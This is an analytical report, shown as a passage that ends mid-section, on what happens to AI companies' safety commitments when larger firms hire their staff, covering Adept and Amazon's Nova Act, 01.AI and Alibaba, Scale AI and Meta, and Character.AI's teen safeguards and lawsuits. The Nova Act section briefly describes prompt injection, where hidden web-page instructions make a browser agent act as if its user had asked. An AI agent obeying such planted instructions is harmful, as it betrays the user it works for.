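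Inflection AI has maintained other documents. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) is marked as updated on 11 August 2026, and its pages on crisis response and content moderation date from 2025. Consumer regulators can act on a misleading privacy policy, and a California law underlies the crisis protocol. No comparable body enforces the technical safety paper or the model documentation, which may partly explain why the newer pages concern Pi's users rather than testing for severe risks.

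A consumer regulator looking into the 2023 policy would first have to establish whether Inflection still presents it to customers as current. The regulator could then use the company's organisation chart and launch records to check whether an independent safety team still exists and can stop a release. It could check promises 2, 3 and 9 against contracts with outside testers, monitoring schedules and records of data reviews.

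## Adept, 01.AI and Scale AI, 2024 to 2026

Inflection had made many safety promises before Microsoft hired its staff. Adept had made hardly any when Amazon hired most of its people in June 2024, so they moved to a company with more rules than Adept had. The reverse happened when Alibaba took on model-training staff from 01.AI, a Chinese developer, around the end of 2024. METR lists 01.AI as a Seoul signatory but does not list Alibaba. Scale AI, which prepares training data for other developers, had signed the White House commitments, as had Meta, which bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive in June 2025.

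### What Amazon got from Adept

Amazon hired all five of Adept's remaining co-founders, including the chief executive, David Luan. AWSInsider's *Amazon snags Adept execs* (2024) reported that about 20 people remained at Adept, with the former head of engineering, Zach Brock, as chief executive. *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back after Amazon hires startup’s* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that Adept had kept about a third of its employees. These figures imply that Adept had about 60 employees before the deal and that about 40 left. Early reports said that only "a few other employees" joined Amazon with the founders, but GeekWire later reported several dozen, which is more consistent with these figures.

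The licence was non-exclusive, according to GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept to boost tech*. It covered Adept's agent technology, its multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) and a few datasets, according to a company statement quoted by Verdict. Amazon denied that the deal was an acquisition, saying it had no interest in owning Adept's business and technology. Rohit Prasad, who then led Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), told employees in a memo that the licence would "accelerate our roadmap" for agents. Amazon could want to use the technology without owning it, and Prasad's memo suggests that it wanted the licence for more than the legal protection that Hutchinson sees in such deals.

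Neither company published the fee, and the press figures measure different things. Albergotti reported that Adept would receive around $25 million and that funds from Amazon would roughly repay investors the $414 million they had put in. This suggests a total of up to about $440 million, or less if Adept repaid investors partly from money it had not yet spent. Luan reportedly oversaw the repayment. Adept's investors did slightly worse than Inflection's, who had made a small profit.

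The remaining company had its models, its sales business and enough money to pay 20 people for a few years, but far too little to train a leading model. It said it would concentrate on products it could sell to businesses right away. Albergotti thought it might do this with open-source models from other developers. Adept had made so few safety statements that Amazon had almost nothing to take over, so the important question is which rules applied to the staff Amazon hired.

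### Amazon's safety framework

Amazon had signed both the White House and Seoul commitments before the Adept staff arrived. But as at Microsoft, the new staff worked for some time without published thresholds. Amazon released its Frontier Model Safety Framework for the Paris summit in February 2025, about seven months after the deal.

Under the framework, Amazon will not deploy a frontier model that reaches any of three capability thresholds unless it has appropriate safeguards. Testers probe the limits of what a model can do. If it reaches a threshold, they tell the senior vice president for the team that built it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then review a plan for safeguards and decide whether to launch based on a second evaluation of whether the safeguards work. Amazon's executives make the final decision, whereas Inflection's 2023 policy let an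 independent safety team block a launch. Amazon's framework is more specific than Inflection's policy about which capabilities would trigger that decision.

The first detailed results bearing on the former Adept team's work came in January 2026, when Krishna, Memelli and colleagues published *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which tested one of Amazon's general models. All of them worked in Amazon's responsible AI group, so the former Adept staff did not run the tests.

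| Risk | Amazon's threshold | Result for Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Expert-level help that lets a non-expert reliably make and deploy a weapon | Below the threshold, but a meaningful improvement in planning radiological attacks |
| Cyberattacks | Help that lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them | Below the threshold; with guidance, it solved 15% of 40 security challenges, against 7.5% for earlier models |
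| Automated AI research | Fully replacing human researchers in developing models that pose severe risks | Below the threshold |

An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, ran the weapons study with nearly 800 participants. After the firm found the radiological problem, Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring on that subject. METR, which had commented on the framework while Amazon was drafting it, reviewed the results on automated AI research. On a difficult test of virology laboratory work, the model scored 29%, while expert virologists with internet access average about 22%. That score did not put the model over the weapons threshold, which requires help that would carry a non-expert all the way to a working weapon. Amazon's thresholds are high enough that a model can beat experts at part of a dangerous task and remain below them.

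### Nova Act, the agent that the former Adept team built

In December 2024 Amazon set up a laboratory in San Francisco around the Adept hires, led by Luan. Its first major release was Nova Act, an agent that operates a web browser, which continued the kind of work the team had done at Adept. When Amazon announced the research preview in March 2025, it gave scores for clicking on the right parts of a page but did not mention any safety evaluation. It told developers that once a task worked reliably, "there's no need to watch it perform each action". Amazon was already using Nova Act in its consumer assistant, Alexa+.

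The first product from the former Adept team came out with about as little public safety information as Adept's own releases, and without Adept's warnings. Only weeks earlier, Amazon had promised in its framework to publish information on safety evaluations when it launched a frontier model. The announcement does not prove that Amazon broke this promise, because Amazon may not have considered an early browser model to be a frontier model. It may also have tested the model without saying so.

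Amazon published much more when Nova Act became a regular service of its cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. The service card, AWS's *Amazon Nova Act* (2025), describes intended uses, limits, filters and test results. Software checks each action the model proposes before the browser carries it out. Uploading files is off by default, and the agent can hand a task to a person. AWS also says it has outside firms attack the system to find weaknesses, "consistent with our Frontier AI Safety Commitments". Amazon thus connects the former Adept team's product with commitments that Amazon made at Seoul and Adept never made.

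Nova Act blocked 96.4% of test prompts asking for unsafe actions, such as fraud or help with weapons, but outsiders cannot judge how hard the test was because Amazon has not released the prompts. AWS warns that it cannot guarantee protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions on a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. It advises customers to restrict the sites the agent may visit and leaves them responsible for testing their own uses.

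These are the most likely ways for a browser agent to do harm, and they fall largely outside Amazon's safety framework. The weapons and cyber thresholds concern what a person could do with a model's help. The research threshold comes closest to covering independent action, but a model would reach it only by replacing human AI researchers entirely. An agent that buys the wrong thing, leaks a customer's data or obeys a hostile web page would fall far short of all three thresholds. Amazon handles such failures under its broader rules for responsible AI, as Microsoft does with everyday harms.

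Even for severe risks, the framework's results apply to Nova Act only indirectly. The agent runs on a custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite, and Krishna and colleagues call their results "indicative" for it. That is reasonable if the additional training only taught the model to use a browser, but access to tools can make a model more dangerous, especially in cyberattacks. Amazon's testers connected Nova 2.0 Lite to an attack agent in a realistic network and found only marginal improvement over a human baseline. This is somewhat reassuring, but they tested the general model in a different agent. The framework requires a fresh evaluation before any major update that could meaningfully enhance a deployed model's capabilities, but it doesn't specify whether a custom version counts as such an update.

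Adept's staff had almost no safety rules to follow until they joined Amazon, which had its own. By the end of 2025, the limits of the team's main product had been described publicly, outside testers had red-teamed it, and Amazon had tested a related model for severe risks.

### Amazon's rules after the team broke up

Most of the people Amazon made the deal to hire did not stay long. Elsen left after four months, and Odena and Nye after about a year. Luan announced in February 2026 that he was leaving to start something new. By then, according to GeekWire, Kelsey Szot was the only one of the five co-founders still at Amazon. Bryan Silverthorn, another former Adept employee, still led research there on training agent models.

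In July 2026 Amazon closed the San Francisco site during layoffs in its AGI organisation. The laboratory had about 80 people at its peak, and more than a dozen of the Adept hires had already left. Nova Act remained on sale. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models to bet* reported that Amazon was also keeping Nova 2 Lite but had stopped developing most of the other Nova models.

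Amazon's safety commitments applied to its models regardless of who had built them, so Nova Act stayed under the same rules when its developers left. Odena and Nye went to Meta, where they came under Meta's safety framework. Luan's next venture is not bound by Amazon's commitments. Researchers can therefore work under three or four sets of safety rules in as many years without making any commitments themselves.

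The closure left one passage of Amazon's framework out of date. The passage names the San Francisco laboratory as one of the ways the company speeds up its safety research. Amazon offered the laboratory only as an example, so closing it broke no promise. Amazon had committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, so the first review was due by February 2026. No revised version seems to be public, though Amazon could have reviewed the text and left it unchanged.

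Amazon continued its frontier research after closing its AGI Lab, under the Berkeley professor Pieter Abbeel. It had hired Abbeel and his team from the robotics start-up Covariant in 2024, in another deal that included a technology licence. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab, and quit a race it never* called the closure the clearest sign that Amazon had stepped back from building the most advanced models. If Amazon had done so, its framework might have run out of models to cover, as Inflection's promises did.

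On 1 December 2026 that group released Ergo, a model for software engineering and office work, and let anyone download its weights. Amazon (2026) announced it as a "frontier open-weights model", which is a fair description for some tasks. Ergo scored 74.2% on one public coding test, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but only 21.3% on a test of scientific work, about a third of what either of those models scored. Because Amazon called the model frontier, it could hardly argue that its framework does not apply.

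Open weights make evaluation before release more important. Several of the framework's safeguards, such as filters on user input and incident response procedures, work best while Amazon runs the model. People who download Ergo can run it without the filters, and Amazon cannot take their copies back. The same was true of Adept's open models in 2023, but those were much weaker. The January 2026 results for Nova 2.0 Lite cannot replace tests of Ergo, which is a different and far more capable model.

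### 01.AI's model-training staff and Alibaba

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded 01.AI to pursue artificial general intelligence. The company was not among the original sixteen Seoul signatories, but METR listed it in December 2025 as having agreed to the commitments without publishing a safety framework. When it agreed is uncertain. If it was among the organisations the British government added to its list on 7 February 2025, it may have signed after losing its model-training team, as Inflection did. It could also have agreed months before the government updated the list.

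In the first week of January 2025, a rumour spread online that 01.AI had sold two teams to Alibaba, one of its main investors. One team did pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, and the other ran the computing infrastructure. TechNode's *01.AI refutes rumors of selling teams to Alibaba* (2025) cites a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that 01.AI laid off both teams in mid-December 2024. By the end of that month, the pre-training team had offers from Tongyi, Alibaba's model division, and the infrastructure team had offers from Alibaba Cloud.

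Lee called the rumours false and said that 01.AI was not selling its pre-training team, infrastructure or computing resources to Alibaba Cloud (Wu and Lu, *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report*, 2025). He told 36Kr that the company rented its computing power and had no chips to sell.

But Lee denied a sale. He did say in the same interview, which appears in English in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, that some team members had joined a laboratory that 01.AI was setting up with Alibaba, and that Alibaba led it. When the interviewer asked whether employees could choose between joining Alibaba and staying, he declined to give details. The article also states that Alibaba Cloud absorbed the infrastructure team.

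The reports are therefore reliable on the main point, that staff who trained 01.AI's largest models went to work under Alibaba. The details are less certain, because TechNode and KrASIA both rely on 36Kr and so do not confirm each other, and Lee's "some" may mean far fewer people than two whole teams. None of these reports described a licence or a payment to 01.AI, which makes this a transfer of staff to an investor and partner, not a full hire-and-license deal.

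For the researchers who moved, the change in public promises was the reverse of the one at Adept. METR does not list Alibaba among the companies with a safety framework or among the signatories that still owe one. This suggests that the researchers left a company that had promised, or was about to promise, to set thresholds for severe risks, and joined one that had not. They may still work under Alibaba's internal rules and Chinese law. The Future of Life Institute has also graded Alibaba, so the company gets some outside scrutiny, though not over whether it has kept a promise made at Seoul.

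Lee expected the joint laboratory's very large models to act as "teachers", whose outputs 01.AI would use to train its own smaller models. The Seoul commitments apply only to a signatory's own frontier models, so if Alibaba owns the teacher, no signatory has promised to test it. The commitments would cover 01.AI's smaller models only if they matched the most advanced in the world, which 01.AI was not aiming for. In that case, the two companies could together build and use a frontier model that the commitments don't cover.

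01.AI has roughly the same defence as Inflection for publishing no framework. Lee said that the company would train nothing larger than Yi-Lightning, its main model of 2024, and that only technology giants could afford to go further, so its models were likely to fall behind the frontier. But the same objection applies as to Inflection, because a short framework could have recorded the limit that Lee described to a journalist. If 01.AI signed only days before the Paris deadline, missing the deadline is partly excusable, but METR still found no framework ten months later.

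### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI joined the White House commitments in September 2023. Its main business was labelling data for developers such as Google and OpenAI, so promises about testing and securing a company's own models fitted it poorly. But the September version had a wider scope clause, so the promises could apply to Scale even if its models were not at the frontier.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gave Scale 11 points out of 30, the same total as Inflection. Most of the other companies also earned at least seven of those points. Scale received four for marking AI-made sound and images, as did 13 of the other 15 companies. It received one each for describing its model's capabilities, listing banned uses and belonging to a forum for sharing information, as did all or nearly all of the others. It scored nothing for protecting model weights,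 but the researchers concede that this promise seems inappropriate for companies that largely do not develop models. The score is little evidence of how carefully Scale tested other developers' models, because the commitments did not cover that work.

On 12 June 2025 Scale announced an investment from Meta, which Scale's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), puts at $14.35 billion. The deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, went to Meta to work on what Meta calls superintelligence. The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake and superintelligence lab* (2025) predicted that several other Scale employees would follow, and cited a CNBC report that Meta chose a minority stake to avoid the regulatory risks of buying the whole company.

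Meta's deal with Scale AI resembles a hire-and-license deal more in purpose than in form. Meta bought a large block of shares, and the two companies expanded an existing commercial relationship. Meta said they would "deepen the work we do together producing data for AI models" (RTÉ, *Meta poaches 28-year-old Scale AI CEO after taking multibillion dollar stake in*). Scale passed Meta's money on to its shareholders, so most of them received cash and kept their shares.

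Alexandr Wang also kept more power over his old company than Suleyman or Luan seem to have done. He remained on Scale's board. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) describes Meta's stake as non-voting. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* offers an explanation from a person familiar with the terms, who said Meta intended to transfer its votes to Wang. This would give him control over Scale that he had not had before. If so, a Meta executive could decide whether Scale keeps its promises, even though Meta itself had no vote.

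Scale's White House commitments did not transfer to Meta, which had only bought shares. They were still in place in June 2025. By then the US government had rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but had not undone the companies' pledges.

Staff who went to Meta came under Meta's promises, which were more extensive on paper. Meta had signed the White House commitments in July 2023 and scored 20 points out of 30 for them, though it also received nothing for protecting model weights. METR lists Meta among the companies with a published safety framework, and does not list Scale as a Seoul signatory. The second version of that framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, sets its thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. This is a sensible test for a developer of large models, but it has little to do with the work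 most of the newcomers had done at Scale.

The larger safety effect may have been on Scale's customers. Developers who hire a data company show it outputs from unreleased models, their safety data and the rules they use to score evaluations. After the deal, they would have been showing these to a company 49% owned by a direct competitor. According to *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, from the investor-research site Sacra, Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 before it pulled back, and OpenAI began winding down its work soon after the deal. The work did not necessarily stop, since both could take it to other suppliers.

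A government that wanted Scale to test an AI model would face a similar difficulty, at least if the model belonged to Meta or one of its rivals. The White House commitments encourage companies to use outside testers but do not require those testers to be independent of other developers. Scale could therefore keep every promise it made in 2023 and still become less useful as an outside tester.

| Start-up | What it had signed | Who hired its staff | What became of the promises | Where the staff went |
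|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adept | Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments | Amazon, which had signed both | There was little to pass on; Amazon's rules applied to the staff and their new products | About two-thirds left, mostly for Amazon; four of the five founders had left Amazon by February 2026 |
| 01.AI | Seoul commitments, after the original sixteen | Alibaba, which METR does not list as a signatory | They stayed with 01.AI, which had published no framework by December 2025 | Some or all of the model-training staff went to Alibaba or a laboratory that it leads |
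| Scale AI | White House commitments, September 2023 | Meta, which had signed them in July 2023 and has a safety framework | They stayed with Scale, though few suited its business | The chief executive went to Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board; reports expected several others to follow |

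## Character.AI after its founders left for Google, August 2024 to September 2026

Character.AI made nearly all of its safety promises after its founders left. On 2 August 2024 it announced that Google would license its technology and hire Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and part of the research team. Less than three months later, the mother of a 14-year-old user who had died by suicide sued both companies. Over the next 13 months, Character.AI added crisis messages, built a separate model for teenagers and then stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters. The boy had died five months before the deal, so the deal did not cause the best-known failure of the company's safeguards. The families who sued agreed to settle before any court decided whether Google was also liable.

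### What Google paid for

The deal cost $2.7 billion, about four times what Microsoft paid in the Inflection deal. Google received a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's then-current language model technology, according to Reuters' *Character.AI signs licensing deal with Google, names interim CEO*. The general counsel, Dominic Perella, immediately became interim chief executive. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that 30 employees moved with the founders. That was about 20% of the staff, according to EM360Tech, which cites a Financial Times interview with Perella. Unlike Inflection and Adept, Character.AI kept most of its employees, losing mainly the researchers who built its models.

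Character.AI used the money to buy out its investors and distributed the shares among its employees, whereas investors in a hire-and-license deal usually keep their shares. Google also gave up a financial interest in the company. It had supplied Character.AI with cloud computing since May 2023 and had received a convertible note, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), which sets out the mother's allegations, says that Google withdrew the note as part of the deal.

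Google's licence covered only the models that existed in August 2024. In The Media Brain's *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in June 2025 (CNN, 2025), called it "purely a backward-looking tech licensing deal" to improve Google's Gemini models. Character.AI could also license the models to others, but defence lawyers told the Florida court in April 2025 that Google was still the only licensee.

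None of these accounts mentions Google taking over a promise to Character.AI's users. The researchers who moved came under Google's own rules. According to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026), Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini and De Freitas became a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

### What a change of model does to the safeguards

On the day of the deal, Character.AI said in a post quoted by Willison (2024) that it would make "greater use of third-party LLMs alongside our own". It planned to put more effort into post-training, in which developers adjust the behaviour of a model already trained on a large body of text. Two months later, Perella said the company had largely stopped competing with richer companies to build language models, according to Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*. Fortune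 (2024) called it the latest start-up to give up on making models.

Character.AI moved away from its own models more slowly than those headlines suggested. In December 2024 the chats still ran on a proprietary model, and AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* dates the shift towards open-source models to 2025. The best snapshot comes from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which required four companion-chatbot companies to answer questions. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* shows that on 30 September 2025 about a third of the models behind Character.AI were still its own. Another 52% were commercial models that outside developers had trained and fine-tuned, and 15% were models that members of open-source communities had adapted and shared. These are percentages of models, not conversations, so the in-house models may have handled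 more or less than a third of the chats.

A chatbot has safeguards both inside the model and around it, and a new model affects them in different ways.

| Safeguard | Where it works | What happens when the company changes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the original training data | Inside the model | The outside developer has already chosen the data |
| Fine-tuning the model to avoid harmful replies | Inside the model | The company must repeat the work on the new model |
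| Filtering what users type | Before the model | The filter still works, since users write much as they did before |
| Filtering what the chatbot answers | After the model | The filter still runs, but may miss more or block more than it used to |
| Pop-ups, time notices and age limits | In the app | Little changes |

If a company has trained its model to stop role-playing when a user mentions self-harm, and then replaces it with an open model, that behaviour is lost until someone trains the new model to do the same. The output filter remains, but it was tuned to the old model's way of writing. The new model may express the same harmful ideas in words the filter misses, or write harmless scenes that it blocks. The company can find these errors only by testing the filter and the new model together.

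eSafety warns that a company using outside models may not know what data they learned from or how their developers fine-tuned them. It adds that the company can still fine-tune them further and remains responsible for filtering. Character.AI told the regulator that it regularly red-teamed every model in use and filtered both prompts and answers. It gave no error rates for its tools, saying that its methods of monitoring did not produce such figures. eSafety did not test any of these answers.

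The company also said the model for under-18s was proprietary and that it had screened that model's training data for child abuse, self-harm and pornography. If so, the switch to outside models mostly affected adults and any children who had given a false age. Those children also got the adult version's looser filters.

In August 2025 Character.AI introduced a new free model, PipSqueak, and announced changes to its content filter in the same update, according to TechIssuesToday. Changing both at once makes it harder to tell which one made the chats safer or less safe. Users had complained for months that the filter was too aggressive, and their complaints also show the commercial pressure on it. 404 Media counted hundreds of forum posts calling the service useless, many from people looking for alternatives.

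### The trust and safety staff

Moderating an app is usually separate work from training its models. Reports of the deal describe Google hiring from the research team, and none mentions trust and safety staff also moving to Google.

The number of safety staff at Character.AI before the deal is unclear. The Information reported that employees had been worried about the products' effects on children. According to Blockchain.News' *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection*, the company said in October 2024 that over the previous six months it had appointed a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy, and expanded its engineering support for safety. Those six months began in April, so the appointments may have come before or after the deal. If both posts were new, the service had run for about a year and a half without them.

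In December 2024 Character.AI's head of trust and safety, Jerry Ruoti, advertised for contract moderators and called the job an opportunity to "help build a function". Asked about the advertisement, the company said it already had a robust team (Harrison Dupré, *Embattled Character.AI Hiring Trust and Safety Staff*). The wording of the advertisement suggests the team was at an early stage, though recruiters use such phrases loosely.

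The first firm figure for Character.AI's safety staff dates from 30 September 2025, when the company reported to eSafety that it had 37 people. Eleven were contract moderators, five were staff moderators, five were engineers who spent at least half their time on safety, and 16 had other safety roles. The three other companies had far fewer safety staff, and two had nobody dedicated to the work. But Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, according to the Kentucky Attorney General, or over half a million for each member of the team. eSafety considered the staff numbers limited for a service of its size. In the three months to the end of September, the company confirmed 5,333 user reports about pornography, child abuse material or self-harm.

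The available evidence suggests that the team was larger a year after the deal than on the day of it, while Inflection's probably shrank. Nobody can calculate how much the team grew without a figure from before August 2024.

### Measures that followed the first lawsuits

Character.AI announced its first set of safety measures on 23 October 2024, as the first lawsuit became public. When a user typed words related to suicide or self-harm, the app would show a pop-up directing them to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. The company also promised better detection of inappropriate content, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*.

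A second update followed within a month. Futurism reporters had found chatbots on the service themed around suicide and paedophilia, and the company responded with a "roadmap" for a safer product, particularly for younger users (Harrison Dupré, *Character.AI Promises Changes After Revelations of Pedophile and Suicide Bots*).

The December measures went furthest, and came days after a second lawsuit alleged that chatbots had given instructions for self-harm, exposed a child to sexualised conversations and hinted that killing one's parents could be acceptable. According to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024), the company had built a separate model for teenagers within the past month to steer conversations away from sensitive or suggestive content. It was also working on parental controls and adding reminders that the chatbots were not real. A notice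 already appeared after an hour of use, and teenagers would "eventually" be unable to dismiss it.

Character.AI told eSafety that the teen model, the parental controls and the hourly notice were all in place by September 2025. This makes Kentucky's later allegation that the product "lacks parental controls" look too broad, unless the state means that the controls were too weak to count. It is not clear from the company's account whether teenagers could still dismiss the notice.

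For adults, the crisis pop-up relied on checking the user's message against a fixed list of terms. For under-18s, a classifier also checked the chatbot's replies. A list of terms cannot catch someone who speaks indirectly. In the first lawsuit, the boy's last messages to the character were about coming home to her and contained no word likely to be on such a list. eSafety recommends tools that follow the mood of a conversation instead. Character.AI had no such tool in September 2025 but said it was developing one.

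### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat for everyone under 18. The change took effect on 24 November, according to Kentucky. Minors could still use other features, including Stories, in which they choose a scenario and the characters play it out. By the time of the announcement, the company faced many lawsuits and an FTC inquiry into how chatbots affect children. Fortune (2025) reports that the company said it wanted to set a "precedent that prioritizes teen safety" and that it was going further than its competitors.

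Some critics doubted that the company could enforce the limit. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* quoted Megan Garcia, the mother who brought the first lawsuit, as saying the age checks were "meaningless without transparency" about how they would work. Another critic, quoted by Fortune, objected that the company had not changed the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent on the chatbots.

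The limit also seems to have taken effect later in some countries than in others. Anand said in 2026 that the company had "entirely shut down" chatbots for under-18s in November 2025. But eSafety reports that Character.AI ended the chats for Australian minors in early 2026, when it also introduced age checks there. Both statements can be true only if Anand was referring to the United States or to the start of a gradual withdrawal.

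Character.AI had also said in October 2025 that it would fund an independent non-profit called the AI Safety Lab. It is unclear whether it did. eSafety's list of improvements that the company had made or planned does not include the lab. In a May 2026 statement about a new lawsuit, the company described its safety work and mentioned "internal reviews and red-teaming" but no outside body. Neither document had to cover the lab, so its absence does not show that the company dropped the plan. Keeping the promise would have been unusually valuable, because almost everything known about Character.AI's safeguards comes from the company itself.

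The other measures of 2026 were smaller. The company said that every chat now carried a prominent disclaimer that the character was not a real person, and further warnings against relying on characters for professional advice. Pennsylvania had just sued it, alleging that its chatbots had practiced medicine unlawfully. Garcia had made a similar complaint in her lawsuit more than a year earlier, about characters presented as licensed therapists. Anand also supported the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill to ban AI companions for all minors, and argued that Apple's and Google's app stores should be the first to check ages. The company had little to lose by supporting the bill once it had removed the chats, and the law would have bound its competitors too.

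### What outsiders found when they looked

There is little outside evidence on whether the measures worked, and most of it is from before the under-18 limit. In December 2024, after Character.AI had twice promised improvements, Futurism found a large number of chatbots that imitated real school shooters or their child victims. Its reporter told the company that many were still online, but had received no answer by the time of publication. The journalists were looking for the worst content, so their searches show that anyone could find it, but not how often an ordinary teenager would have come across it.

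The non-profit Common Sense Media published a risk assessment in April 2025, four months after Character.AI announced its teen model. Kentucky's complaint cites it as evidence that the chatbots made sexual remarks to children and trivialised self-harm and substance abuse. The complaint also quotes a finding that the guardrails were particularly ineffective in voice mode. Changing the model would not necessarily fix this, because the software that transcribes speech and reads answers aloud can also introduce errors.

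eSafety found that none of the four companies had robust age checks in the third quarter of 2025. They relied on what users said when signing up and on ratings in the app stores. In the regulator's survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 5% had used Character.AI, more than any other companion app. A teen model protects only the teenagers who admit to being teenagers, so this gap weakened the main measure of December 2024 as well.

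Kentucky alleged in January 2026 that children could still get around Character.AI's age limit and open unrestricted chats by entering a false date of birth. The state's complaint presents only one side and does not give the number of attempts or how often they succeeded. If the allegation is true, the limit the company had announced depended on children entering their real ages. A fair test would create many new accounts, with ages and behaviour that should trigger the checks, and count how many could still open unrestricted chats. Results may also differ between countries, because the company did not introduce its checks everywhere at the same time.

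### What the families said about Google

Garcia's case contains the fullest argument against Google. According to the complaint, Shazeer and De Freitas asked Google in 2021 to release their conversational model, LaMDA. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to stay and keep developing the technology. They began working on their start-up while still employed at Google and left that November. These dates avoid the contradiction in Kentucky's account.

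Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI, and that its cloud services and chips were indispensable to the product. On this account the founders created a separate company to get around Google's safety rules and protect its brand, then came back through the 2024 deal and left behind a "shell of a company". The boy, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app in April 2023 and died on 28 February 2024. (The court's order gives the year of his death as 2025, an evident slip, since the case itself began in 2024.)

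A Google spokesperson replied that the companies were "entirely separate" and that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google also said it had only a licensing agreement and no ownership stake, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. That was the position after the deal. When the boy was using the app, Google had no such licence, but it held the convertible note and supplied the computing power.

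### What the Florida court decided

On 21 May 2025 the federal court allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including those against Google. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim, so the court did not decide whether Google had done anything wrong.

The court accepted two grounds for holding Google liable. One treats Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and this integration made the product defective. The court said that Character.AI's use of technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not be enough. But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed technology directly and provided the infrastructure on which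 the model ran.

The other way Google could be liable is for aiding and abetting, which requires that it actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially helped it. The court cited Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA as support for knowledge. It cited the cloud services as support for substantial help, saying Google had tailored them to Character.AI's needs. The court contrasted this with a Supreme Court case in which terrorists had used Twitter in the same way as everyone else.

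The inference about knowledge may be the weaker of the two. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that the court could not yet consider what Google had done about the problems since 2021, or how Character.AI had changed the technology. Such evidence might have shown that Google believed the dangers had been dealt with. Knowing that one model has risks is also quite different from knowing that another company is selling a defective product two years later.

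Both of Garcia's routes to holding Google liable rest on what it allegedly did before August 2024 as the founders' earlier employer and as a supplier, not on the hiring or the licence. She did not need to argue that Google had inherited Character.AI's liabilities, and the court did not consider successor liability in this part of its ruling. A hiring company that had never employed the founders or rented them computers could not be sued on the same facts.

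The deal did matter to the claims against the founders, who live in California. Garcia conceded that the usual rules gave a Florida court no authority over them. She argued instead that the company was their "alter ego", with no real existence of its own. To establish this, she had to prove that they dominated the company, used it for an improper purpose and caused harm by doing so. The court gave her 90 days to gather evidence, after which the founders could again object to its authority over them. She would have had some difficulty showing that the deal had left only a shell, because the company kept about four-fifths of its staff and still ran an app with millions of users.

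Two other parts of the ruling affect which safety failures a company can be sued for. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, but the court was "not prepared" to accept this so early in the case. The court also treated the app as a product for claims about harm caused by its design, such as the lack of age checks or of a way to report problems, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. A plaintiff would therefore have a stronger claim over a missing safeguard than over something offensive the chatbot said.

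### The settlement and Kentucky's suit

In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and several others brought by families in states including Colorado, Texas and New York. Nolan reports that the court filings disclosed no terms and contained no admission of liability. The settlement is poor evidence that Google was liable, because companies often pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. It also leaves the Florida ruling as one trial court's view of unproven allegations, and other courts do not have to follow that ruling.

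Kentucky sued Character.AI, Shazeer and De Freitas, but not Google, on 8 January 2026, the day of Nolan's report. The state relies on its own consumer protection and common law and disclaims any federal claim, which should help it keep the case in state court. It says the founders personally designed and coded much of the model and directed the company's conduct. It also says De Freitas had co-developed an even earlier chatbot, Meena, which Google also declined to release over safety concerns.

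This is the clearest attempt in any of these cases to hold people responsible after they changed employers. But it concerns what the founders did at Character.AI, and it would not impose any duty on their new employer or require the founders to carry out Character.AI's promises.

The timing of the founders' departure creates a problem for Kentucky. They were in charge when the service launched in 2022 and for nearly two years afterwards, so the state can plausibly blame them for the original design. But the complaint also attacks Stories and the weak age checks of November 2025, introduced 15 months after the founders left, and it generally treats the three defendants as a single enterprise. To hold the founders personally liable for the later decisions, Kentucky would presumably have to show that they still had some control or that those failures followed from their earlier choices.

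### Whether the deal caused the safety failures

At first glance, the deal appears to have made Character.AI unsafe. The company lost both founders and the researchers who understood its model best, put a lawyer in charge and began replacing its technology. Within months, families were suing it and reporters were finding dreadful chatbots on its platform.

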